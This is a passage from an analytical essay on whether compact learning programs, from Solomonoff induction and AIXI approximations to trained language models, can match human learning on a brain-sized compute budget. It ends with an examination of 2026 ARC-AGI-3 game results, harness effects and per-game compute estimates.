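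Solomonoff built his plans for a learning machine around such training sequences. In his *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, the machine starts by assigning equal probability to every choice at each point of a candidate program. After each solved problem, it updates these probabilities so that functions it has used often become more probable in suitable contexts. Better compression of earlier solutions shortens later searches. If the machine's experience lets it write a solution in half as many bits, the solution's probability rises to its square root, so a search of $10^{24}$ trials becomes one of $10^{12}$.

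Özkural tested this idea with six simple problems, in which a program had to work out a function from examples. The search took 245 seconds with updates between problems and 7,150 seconds without them. With updates, it found the fourth power 272 times faster, by defining a squaring function and applying it twice. The experiment confirms that reuse can greatly shorten the search, but the target functions were very simple. The programming language also included ready-made operations, and Özkural acknowledges that a high-level language already contains much intelligence.

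A training sequence also contains knowledge, because its designer has to know which steps lead to the goal. Grace Solomonoff asks how a machine could learn something that no teacher knows. She suggests running short searches on every available piece of data and keeping the few regularities they find, but she expects this to be very slow.

To support the generality claim, a program would have to find its own library of useful algorithms through ordinary experience rather than be given one. Hutter remarks that such algorithms could be given to AIXI as its first observation, but that it would then be cheating to say nobody had built them in. He also concedes that practical systems should have special-purpose algorithms from the start.

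### Retained work

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) explains in general terms how earlier work can reduce the computation that later work needs. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defines a system's "grasp" of a task as the levels of performance it can reach with each amount of computation, given fixed information about the task. A system with little grasp may still succeed by "grind", which means using a lot of computation.

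In one of his examples, a system must find the single n-bit string that a given test accepts. Without help it may have to test all $2^n$ strings, and each correct bit given as a hint halves that number. For a 40-bit string, 30 correct bits reduce the search from about $10^{12}$ tests to 1,024. Unlike a hint, which helps once, information that the system stores can help repeatedly. Sunehag calls stored information "work-reducing" if removing it would increase the minimum computation needed to get the same result.

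Such information can be a very short rule instead of a table of answers. For example, suppose each cell in a long row holds a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own and keeps 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps by direct simulation takes 524,800 updates. But the contributions of most cells cancel out, so the same answer comes from applying the even-odd rule once to two starting values, the cell's own and that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. This shortcut works whenever the number of steps is a power of two.

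Finding the shortcut also takes computation. Sunehag describes a search that tests every possible routine up to a chosen length on a set of training tasks and keeps the one that requires the least total work. Each candidate runs alongside an exhaustive search for the answers, so a routine that never halts cannot block the test. The chosen routine needs no more work on the training tasks than exhaustive search alone. However, the number of candidates doubles with every bit of length, and the routine is not guaranteed to save work on other tasks.

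When a system keeps its results from one stage to the next, a task that would be laborious from the original starting point can become easy. One system in Sunehag's paper reports whether a growing string contains an even or odd number of ones. Starting afresh for each of 1,000 lengths takes 501,500 units of work in total, but keeping the last answer and its place in the string reduces this to 2,000. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) similarly proposes that an agent should learn structure from past data that shortens the reasoning needed for new tasks.

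This explains how a person could solve a new game within minutes on a brain's running budget. Most of the search happened earlier, in evolution, in childhood and in the culture that produced games with keys and doors. Sunehag's framework includes this earlier work as well as the work of playing, but doesn't predict how much earlier work human flexibility requires.

### Approximations that run

Researchers have also built agents that follow AIXI's design closely enough to test it. The best known is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues described in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). It replaces both of AIXI's impossible calculations with approximations that a computer can run.

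The agent uses context trees instead of all programs. A context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. For example, a tree might predict that the bit after 01 is usually 1, whatever came earlier. There are 26 different trees that use at most the last three bits and 458,330 that use at most the last five. Veness and colleagues let their agent use up to the last 96 bits, which allows more than $2^{2^{95}}$ trees. A method called context tree weighting averages over all of them exactly, giving simpler trees more weight. Because the trees share branches, the method updates only about one number per level of the tree for each new bit.

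The agent simulates a limited number of possible futures, concentrating on the most promising actions, instead of considering all of them as AIXI does. Veness and colleagues reported how much experience and planning it needed to play at or near the best possible level in several small environments.

| Environment | Decisions for learning | Simulated futures per decision | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
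| Finding a goal on a 4-by-4 grid | 25,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 seconds |
| A small maze where different places look alike | 50,000 | 500 | 0.9 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 5,000 | 8.4 seconds |
| Rock, paper, scissors against a predictable opponent | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 4.8 seconds |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 seconds |

The same program learned all of these, which is good evidence that the design is general within its range. It also ran on an ordinary computer of the time, with far less computing power than a brain's running budget. But a player makes at most five moves in a game of noughts and crosses, so 500,000 decisions amount to at least 100,000 games, while a person needs only a few.

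In a version of Pacman with limited vision, the agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them harmless. This is partly because the context trees have to learn about each recent history separately, even if two histories mean the same thing, and cannot use anything that happened before the last 96 bits. Veness and colleagues removed the factor $2^l$ by excluding most of the programs that made AIXI universal.

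Later versions added more knowledge. In 2022, Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng published an agent that uses logical formulas to pick out relevant features of its history and applies context tree weighting to those features. They tested it on controlling epidemics in large networks of contacts, where raw histories would be far too long. In 2024, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter let a human operator supply new candidate models while the agent was running. These agents can handle larger problems by relying on people to provide suitable features or models, so they offer less support for the generality claim.

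CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu (2025), comes closer to Solomonoff's original idea. It solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test that Chollet published along with his measure of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. CompressARC is a neural network with 76,000 adjustable weights. It starts each puzzle with random weights and no training on other puzzles.

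The network learns to generate the whole puzzle from a random-looking code. Training adjusts the weights and the code to reduce an estimate of the total description length, which is the information in the code plus the bits needed to correct mistakes in the known grids. The network also generates the missing grid, but its output there is not corrected. If the shortest description it finds captures the rule, the missing grid is likely to be right.

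CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles and about 35 per cent of the easier training puzzles, taking roughly 20 minutes per puzzle on a graphics card for home computers. At full speed, the card would perform about $3.5\times10^{16}$ operations in that time, so each puzzle used at most about 35 seconds of a brain's running budget. Solim LeGris and colleagues (2024) found that people solved about 64 per cent of the evaluation puzzles on average, with up to three attempts at each.

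Liao and Gu built some knowledge into the network by designing it to treat colours as interchangeable and to handle turned or mirrored grids alike. It fails at puzzles that require counting, many repeated steps or planning, and it never has to choose actions in order to learn. Still, it solves a fifth of the evaluation puzzles with no earlier experience, which is the best evidence from these systems that a short learner can solve some unfamiliar problems on a small computing budget. CompressARC can set 76,000 weights, which enumeration could never do, because the error in its current description indicates which way to change each weight, so every failed attempt helps to improve the next one.

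## Trained networks as approximations of universal induction

CompressARC, the network in Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), trains from scratch on every puzzle. Developers of language models instead train one large network on text from many sources, fix its weights, and use it for every new problem. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 40 trillion times as much computation as the model needs to produce one token.

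Researchers at Google DeepMind have argued that this kind of training approximates universal induction. On their account, a network that learns to predict many sources comes to behave like a Bayesian mixture over them, much as Solomonoff's predictor is a mixture over all computable sources. The search through programs happens once, during training, and each later prediction takes little computation. If this works well enough, the computation for that search counts toward the development budget, which the existence claim leaves unlimited, rather than the running budget.

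### Why prediction loss is lowest at the mixture

Suppose a network trains on tosses of two coins. Coin A lands heads 80 per cent of the time and coin B 20 per cent. Each training sequence consists of repeated tosses of one coin, picked at random. The network isn't told which coin it is. Before each toss, it uses the earlier tosses to give a probability of heads. The counts in 1,000 typical sequences are as follows.

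| Tosses so far | Sequences from A | Sequences from B | Next toss is heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 500 | 500 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.50 |
| heads | 400 | 100 | 340 of 500 | 0.68 |
| heads, heads | 320 | 20 | 260 of 340 | 0.76 |
| heads, tails | 80 | 80 | 80 of 160 | 0.50 |

After one head, the network minimizes its average log loss by giving another head a probability of 0.68, the true share. The loss is then 0.904 bits, compared with 0.962 bits for a prediction of 0.8 (as if the coin were certainly A) and 1 bit for even odds. Bayes's rule gives the same answer. One head makes coin A 80 per cent likely, so the chance of another head is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. Nobody has to program Bayes's rule into the network, because any other prediction has a higher loss. The trained network can adapt to the current coin without changing its weights, because its input includes the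 earlier tosses.

The same holds for any number of sources. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, write the average loss of a predictor ρ as

$$\text{loss}(\rho)=\text{loss}(\xi)+D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

Here ξ is the mixture that weights each source by its share of the training data. The divergence D is the extra loss from using ρ instead of ξ, and it is never negative. If the sources were all the computable ones, with weights of about $2^{-K}$, the best predictor would be Solomonoff's. The formula doesn't guarantee that a real network, with limited size and an imperfect training method, will get close to the mixture.

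### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tested how close networks can get to universal induction in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). If a universal computer runs random bits as a program, each program of $\ell$ bits has a $2^{-\ell}$ chance of being run, so the outputs are samples from the universal prior. Since some programs never stop, the researchers ended each run after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. Their programming language has only seven instructions.

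They trained five types of network, each in three sizes, on 64 million sequences, in 500,000 batches of 128. They also trained networks on two easier kinds of data: sequences from context trees, the simple predictors that MC-AIXI-CTW averages over, and 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

The context trees allow a direct check, because a known algorithm computes the ideal mixture over them. The largest transformer, the type of network behind most language models, matched this ideal. The largest LSTM, an older type that reads one symbol at a time, came close. This is good evidence that training can produce a Bayesian mixture, at least over a small class of sources.

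Nobody can compute the ideal predictor for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on its loss from the length of the program behind each sequence. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, although they never saw the programs. But the researchers call the limit loose, so the networks may have been far from the ideal. Larger networks did better, and every network did worse on the output of longer programs.

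Longer programs are a problem because random sampling hardly ever produces a particular one. If all seven instructions are equally likely, a given program of nine instructions appears once or twice in 64 million samples, while a given program of twenty almost certainly never appears. To predict the output of long programs, a network has to generalise from the patterns they share with other programs.

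Two further results limit the conclusions the experiment can support. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs did better. Training on random programs raised the transformers' accuracy on the algorithmic tasks only slightly. Transfer from random programs matters most for the generality claim, because these programs contain no knowledge of the human world. In 2025 Peter Bloem reported that networks he had trained on the output of random computations showed some transfer to real-world data and learned faster when trained further on such data.

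Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that the sampling can favour some programs over others without losing universality, as long as every program can still be drawn. In their programming language, a better choice of probabilities produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They also note that language models have an advantage over networks trained on random programs, because their training text was written by people and resembles the tasks people want done. This makes flexible behaviour easier to get, but much of that behaviour then depends on knowledge in the data.

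Using little compute per prediction also limits what a network can predict. A network may need s layers to predict data from a program that runs for s steps, unless it finds a shortcut. A language model can avoid needing the extra layers by writing out intermediate steps, but this takes more compute. Training also doesn't remove the cryptographic limits on fast predictors.

### Language models as compressors

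Any good predictor can serve as a compressor. Arithmetic coding stores a symbol in about $-\log_2 p$ bits if the predictor gave it a probability p, so the size of the compressed file is almost exactly the predictor's total log loss. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used arithmetic coding to test language models on images and recorded speech, split into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, compressed the images to 43.4 per cent of their original size and the speech to 16.4 per cent. The standard image format PNG compressed the images to 58.5 per cent, and the audio format FLAC compressed the speech to 30.3 per cent.

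Chinchilla's weights stayed fixed during the test, so it must have either learned the regularities of pictures and speech from the preceding bytes or used patterns that pictures and speech share with its training data. A mixture over many sources would show this kind of adaptation.

The percentages leave out the size of the compressor itself. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each test set was one gigabyte. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) report in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* that large models compress worse than standard algorithms once their parameters are counted. They trained much smaller transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound, and found sizes at which these could compete with the standard algorithms. But unlike the large models, the small ones were generally weak on kinds of data missing from their training.

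Under the existence claim, a program can store as much knowledge as its memory can hold, so Chinchilla's size doesn't count against the claim. The generality claim is harder to support with these results, because the models that could handle unfamiliar data had stored an enormous amount from their training.

An unreviewed preprint, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), objects that good compression doesn't show that a network weights programs by their length. For example, the dictionary compressor LZW, which replaces repeated passages with short references, works well on ordinary text but cannot shorten the binary digits of π, although a short program can print them. A low prediction loss on human data indeed doesn't establish universal induction, but a program can match people without it, since people wouldn't recognise a long stretch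 of π's binary digits either.

According to the preprint *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), a network that minimises its prediction loss plus a suitable penalty on large weights compresses its training data nearly as well as the shortest possible program. The ratio of the two description lengths approaches 1 as the complexity of the tasks goes to infinity. The result holds only in that limit, and it assumes that training finds the network that minimises this total, which ordinary training methods cannot guarantee.

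### From a predictor to an agent

In their peer-reviewed survey *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue that a network trained to predict the next token across many tasks also learns to identify the current task from context.

*From AGI to ASI*, the Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, argues that this method of training could in principle continue all the way to the universal predictor. Training on internet-scale data would then approximate universal compression with limited resources, and the approximation would improve with scale. The report extends the argument to agents, which must also choose actions. AIXI's predictor can in principle handle most of the task, so developers could obtain a general agent by adding planning and search to a trained predictor.

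Two papers address the step from prediction to action, one by Elliot Catt and colleagues (2023) and one by Kim and Lee (2026). AIXI plans by comparing every possible future. Catt and colleagues designed an agent, Self-AIXI, that also predicts its own actions. Before each button press in a game, it estimates how much reward would follow from pressing each button and then acting as it usually does, and it presses the button with the highest estimate. Each press is added to the data it uses to predict its own actions, so its usual behaviour improves. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI, given an ideal predictor, converges to AIXI in the limit. They did not estimate how well a trained network would do after a few minutes of play.

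Current agents follow this recipe only in part. Meulemans and colleagues, whose embedded agents also predict their own actions, observe that developers usually train the predictor further by trial and error to repeat what has worked, instead of having it predict the future and plan accordingly. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether such training teaches a model to plan implicitly. They also say today's models have clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. They see no fundamental theoretical obstacle to present methods but do not regard the case for them as conclusive.

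AIXI is a learning method, so the fair comparison is with a network's design and training method, before the network has seen any data. A trained model corresponds to an AIXI that has already seen the same data. The training method can be short and contain little knowledge of the world, as the generality claim requires, but the training data then count as experience. DeepSeek-V3's training text contained roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by the age of thirteen. Children also learn from sight and touch, but the difference is too large to call their experience comparable to the model's.

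### How a small average error becomes a large one

The argument assumes that a network close to the mixture on average is nearly as good as the mixture. Li and Teng tested this assumption mathematically in an unreviewed preprint from October 2026. They say they used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, which they then checked.

Let η be the network's extra log loss compared with the mixture, added up over a whole sequence and averaged over the training sources. For a source with weight w in training, Li and Teng prove that the total squared error is at most 1.1 times

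$$\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}$$

The first term also applies to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, while the second comes from imperfect training. Under the universal prior, $w$ is about $2^{-K}$, so the second term is about $\eta\cdot2^{K}$.

Suppose η is only 0.01 bits and the source takes 20 bits to describe. Then

$$0.01\times2^{20}\approx10{,}486$$

Li and Teng's proof explains how a small increase in average loss can allow thousands of mistakes on one source. A source might always print the same sequence, whose opening occurs in only one of every $2^{20}$ training sequences. A network could predict exactly as the mixture does, except that after this opening it gives even odds on each of the next 10,485 bits. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit of loss, and the opening is so rare that the average loss per training sequence rises by less than 0.01 bits. On this source, the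 network gets about half of the 10,485 bits wrong, while the ideal predictor would make at most about 20 mistakes in total.

If the network had to make one such prediction per frame at 60 frames per second, it would be guessing for almost three minutes, longer than Dubey and colleagues' players took on average to finish their original game. The number of predictions at risk grows quickly with the source's description length:

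| Description length of the source | Mistakes by the ideal predictor, at most about | Predictions that can be left to chance if η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10 | 10 |
| 20 bits | 20 | 10,485 |
| 30 bits | 30 | 11 million |
| 40 bits | 40 | 11 billion |

Each extra bit of description doubles the possible damage, so η would have to halve to offset this. For real language models, η is probably far above 0.01 because it adds up over the whole sequence. An excess of a thousandth of a bit per token comes to 100 bits over 100,000 tokens. Nobody can measure η exactly, since that would require computing the ideal mixture.

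Li and Teng proved that, for each of infinitely many computable sources, some predictor with an average error of at most η makes errors of this order. Other predictors with the same η may do much better.

The network's extra squared error is much smaller on average, at most 0.69η when sources are weighted as in training, or 0.007 in the example. The source where the network fails has a squared error of about 5,240, but with a weight of one in a million it adds only 0.005 to the average. A model can therefore have an excellent average score and still fail completely in particular environments.

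Developers can protect an environment by giving it more weight in training. If a family of games makes up 1 per cent of the training data, the second term for the family as a whole is only $0.01/0.01=1$. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add targeted or synthetic examples of important but rare tasks. This supports the construction claim when developers know which environments matter, but they can't prepare this way for games that nobody has thought of.

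The choice of universal computer also matters more for a trained network than for the ideal predictor. If description lengths on two computers differ by at most c bits, switching between them adds at most about c bits to the ideal predictor's loss. For an approximate predictor, the limit on the average error also includes η multiplied by a factor of up to $4^c$, which is about a million when c = 10. The guarantee for a network trained on one computer's random programs may therefore be useless for environments that are simple only on another computer.

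### When the agent chooses its own situations

An agent's actions determine which situations its predictor faces, and these may be situations that training seldom included. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, another unreviewed preprint from October 2026, extends Li and Teng's analysis to this case. Let κ be the largest factor by which the agent reaches any situation more often than the training runs did. Suwandi proves that in infinitely many computable environments the prediction error can be of the order of

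$$\kappa\,\eta\cdot2^{K}$$

If the agent always takes an action that occurred in only one training run in a hundred, κ is 100. With η = 0.01 and K = 20, the error can then be on the order of a million.

Planning can make matters worse because a planner seeks high predicted rewards, including those the predictor overestimates. Suppose a game consists of 20 button presses, each either left or right. Every sequence wins half the time except 20 left presses, which wins a quarter of the time. The predictor is right about all the others but gives this one a three-quarters chance of winning. Random presses during training produce it about once in a million games, so the average error is less than a millionth of a bit. The planner nevertheless picks this sequence and wins half as often as it could have.

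An environment's rarity doesn't increase the possible error until the observations start to distinguish it from more common environments. As long as a rare game looks exactly like common ones, the network has met the same situations many times in training. Suwandi measures the evidence for an environment as the number of bits by which the observations have raised its probability. After five bits of evidence, rarity multiplies the possible error by 32 instead of $2^{20}$. The full factor applies only when the observations have practically identified the environment. The factor κ is separate, so untried actions can still increase the possible error in a game that looks familiar.

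Estimates of average reward across environments are also fairly reliable if the agent's behavior is close to that in the training runs. If a game's total reward lies between 0 and 1 and η is 0.01, the predicted average reward is off by at most 0.06 when κ is 1. When κ is 100, the bound rises to 0.59, which is too loose to be of much use.

Neither preprint shows that trained networks concentrate their errors in rare environments. The predictors in the proofs fail on one chosen source and predict everything else perfectly. A real network uses the same weights for common and rare games, so what it learns about keys and doors in one may help it in the other. Suwandi shows that the penalty can occur even with a computable predictor, but leaves open whether limits on the predictor's running time, size or training method would reduce it.

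These results predict that an agent running on a human brain's computing budget will perform well in environments similar to those that were common in its training. They offer no useful guarantee for rare environments, even ones that people find easy. If a network's errors are concentrated in rare environments, it will keep a high average on familiar kinds of task but fail some new games almost completely. If its knowledge carries over to new games, its performance will decline more gradually as they become less like its training data.

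## Evidence from current systems in unfamiliar environments

Only experiments can show how well real networks perform in environments that were rare in their training. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small video games without instructions, has provided a direct test since March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation built it to compare AI systems with people playing a game for the first time. The best system scored below 1 per cent in March and 100 per cent in November.

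### How the games and scores work

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules the player has learned.

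The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the designers limited the usefulness of prior knowledge. They relied only on basic expectations about objects, shapes, simple physics and agents with goals, which Chollet regards as inborn. No game contains letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys. The designers also compared games with each other, and considered two too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as their separate solutions combined. Except on some easy first levels, random moves should solve a level less than once in 10,000 attempts.

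Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of 55 others, which has a small risk of leaking because the games pass through the companies' systems. It reserves the last 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly have different rules.

To set the human baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

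The score depends on the number of actions. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it and takes the upper median, such as the third best of five. If that person needed h actions and the program needed a, the program's score for the level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A program that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore scores 1 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that, at the launch in March, a level's score could not exceed 100 per cent and the baseline was the second-best of the ten players. In April the foundation changed the baseline to the upper median and began to give a little extra credit for beating it. A program can now make up for a slow level with a fast one, but its total for a game still cannot exceed 100 per cent.

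Later levels count for more. A five-level game might go as follows.

| Level | Person's actions | Program's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 1/15 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 2/15 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3/15 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 4/15 |
| 5 | 40 | not finished | 0 | 5/15 |

The program finishes four of the five levels and scores 47 per cent. The foundation ends an attempt at a level after five times the median human number of actions. A program that finished every level just inside that limit would score about 4 per cent, so slow learners get very little credit.

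### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

The main results on the hidden games in 2026 were these:

| When | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory handling | 99.9% |
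| October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.46% |
| November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines how two models from the spring, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, reasoned as they played. They often learned what an action did without learning the rule of the game. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which the player must reproduce a picture by turning a container and pouring paint. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had learned which action turned the container and which one poured, but it never learned that it had to line the container up before pouring.

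The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated one game as *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and wasted its moves playing it that way. A planner can fail this way when its predictor treats a rare situation as a common one. Misleading pictures similarly slowed down Dubey and colleagues' players, but those people recovered and finished the game.

By September this weakness had almost disappeared on these games. Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. The model turned what it saw into short logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. Buntz (2026) adds in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that Astra averaged 51.7 per cent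 fewer moves per level than the human baseline.

Other developers soon followed, and in November ARC Prize listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent, alongside GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent. The list doesn't separate results by harness, so these figures may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7 per cent.

Smaller models on the same list did far worse, although several do very well on the foundation's earlier tests. ARC-AGI-2 uses static puzzles like ARC-AGI-1's, but harder ones.

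| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |

Skill at inferring rules from given examples is evidently not enough when a system has to act to find the evidence. The large models' success therefore needs another explanation, such as greater size, better memory handling or training on interactive tasks.

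### What an agent remembers between moves

An AI model plays through a harness, which controls what the model can still see of its earlier moves and thoughts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) criticizes the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

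OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that such settings are fair if the company didn't develop them for this test and offers them to all its customers. He accepted that companies might use different settings, provided they clearly report them and the cost.

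In September the foundation therefore tested Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which lets the model choose notes to carry forward, and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's memory handling. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the second harness even at the setting for no reasoning. Forgetting apparently lowered Astra's score more than a lack of reasoning before each move did.

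TNW rightly treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with earlier models. For a comparison with people, the 99.9 per cent is more relevant, because people remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. The existence claim also concerns a whole program, including its memory system.

A harness can also contain the answers. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. With a harness from a team at Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, compared with 0 per cent without it. On another game it scored 0 per cent either way. The foundation concluded that hand-made strategies don't transfer to unseen games. The example doesn't clearly show this, because the report doesn't list the first game among the three the researchers worked on. The harness may have suited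 some new games and not others.

For the same reason, results on the public games are weak evidence. The foundation published a harness that scores 100 per cent on these games by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results, lists Tycho, an agent by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati. Tycho can have a second program build a working model of the game, which it tests against observations and uses for planning. It scored 100 per cent on the 25 public games for $2,986. This shows that the method can work, but Tycho's designers could study the games beforehand.

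### Practice on similar games

Even the hidden games may be less new to a model than to a person. A company could train a model on thousands of generated grid games with unexplained rules, so that the model would already have practice when it took the real test. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to the grid's colours by the numbers the puzzles use, although nobody had told it about that numbering or named the test.

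The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 offer more protection against prior training because they differ from the published ones. But they share the same format, and the foundation's tests cannot show how many similar games Astra or GPT-6.2 were trained on. Astra's standard-harness score was eight times Sol's, which could reflect either a broad improvement or extensive training on this kind of game.

Such practice wouldn't refute the existence claim, which rules out only prior knowledge of the test environments, and people have also played games before. But it would narrow the conclusion, because a model that had practised on a hundred thousand grid games might still fail in a new kind of environment.

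### Who counts as a typical person

When the foundation says that people can solve every game, it means that at least two of ten people finished each one. Many of the others gave up or ran out of time. The baseline for each level comes only from people who completed it, so it is higher than a typical tester's performance. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. By that estimate, Sol with its memory intact was already not far behind an average tester in July. The commentator Alberto, however, wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but it based its estimate on the official records, and one would expect a low average if many testers didn't finish.

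Counting only actions also favours a machine that thinks for a long time before each one. The testers received $5 for each game they solved, with no bonus for using few actions. For a person, trying a button is often quicker than reasoning about it. People might have used fewer actions if each one had cost them money. Astra's lower action count shows that it needs little experience to learn these games, but not that it plans better than a person trying to save actions.

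The foundation draws a limited conclusion. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Kamradt states that the model effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. But TNW quotes the foundation as "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and Knoop as saying that evidence of AGI is lacking. According to Buntz, the foundation doesn't make that claim because the games are bounded and deterministic, while the world outside them is open-ended.

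The games also lack some of the difficulties that weaken the guarantees for agents. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a player can restart a level at any time and that restarting counts as a single action. No mistake is therefore permanent. The games contain no other players whose behaviour the agent must predict, and the agent knows that its theory was good enough when it finishes a level.

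### The computation behind one game

The score does not measure computation, which the existence claim limits. ARC Prize reported that the run in which Astra scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. Converting this cost into a number of operations requires some assumptions.

Suppose that OpenAI uses chips like Nvidia's H100, which perform $10^{15}$ FLOP/s at full speed, and that one rents for between $2 and $4 an hour. If the whole price paid for chips at $2 an hour, and they always ran at full speed, one game would take

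$$\frac{342}{2}\times3{,}600\ \text{s}\times10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}\approx6\times10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

But the amount of computation could be lower, because the price may include profit and some of the company's research spending, and chips that run language models spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If only a quarter of the price pays for chips, at $4 an hour, and they run at 5 per cent of full speed, the result is $4\times10^{18}$ FLOP. More efficient chips, or a price below cost, would raise the figures.

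The price per token gives a second estimate of the computation per game. TNW reports that OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens that the model reads and $50 per million that it writes. At those prices, Astra could write 6.8 million tokens or read 34 million for $342. The computation per token depends on the number of active parameters, which OpenAI has not published for Astra. If Astra had only 37 billion, like DeepSeek-V3, and all the money were spent on writing, a game would take $5\times10^{17}$ FLOP. If it had a trillion and all the money were spent on reading, a game would take $7\times10^{19}$ FLOP.

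A brain that runs at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for the 8.1 minutes of a typical successful attempt performs about $5\times10^{17}$ operations.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP per game | Compared with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rental, low | $4\times10^{18}$ | 8 times |
| Chip rental, high | $6\times10^{20}$ | 1,300 times |
| Token prices, low | $5\times10^{17}$ | about the same |
| Token prices, high | $7\times10^{19}$ | 140 times |

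The two methods' estimates of Astra's computation overlap between 8 and 140 times the person's. On a machine limited to $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, Astra would then need between one hour and 19 hours for a game that a person finishes in eight minutes. It would not meet the standard for the existence claim, which gives the program the same playing time as the person.

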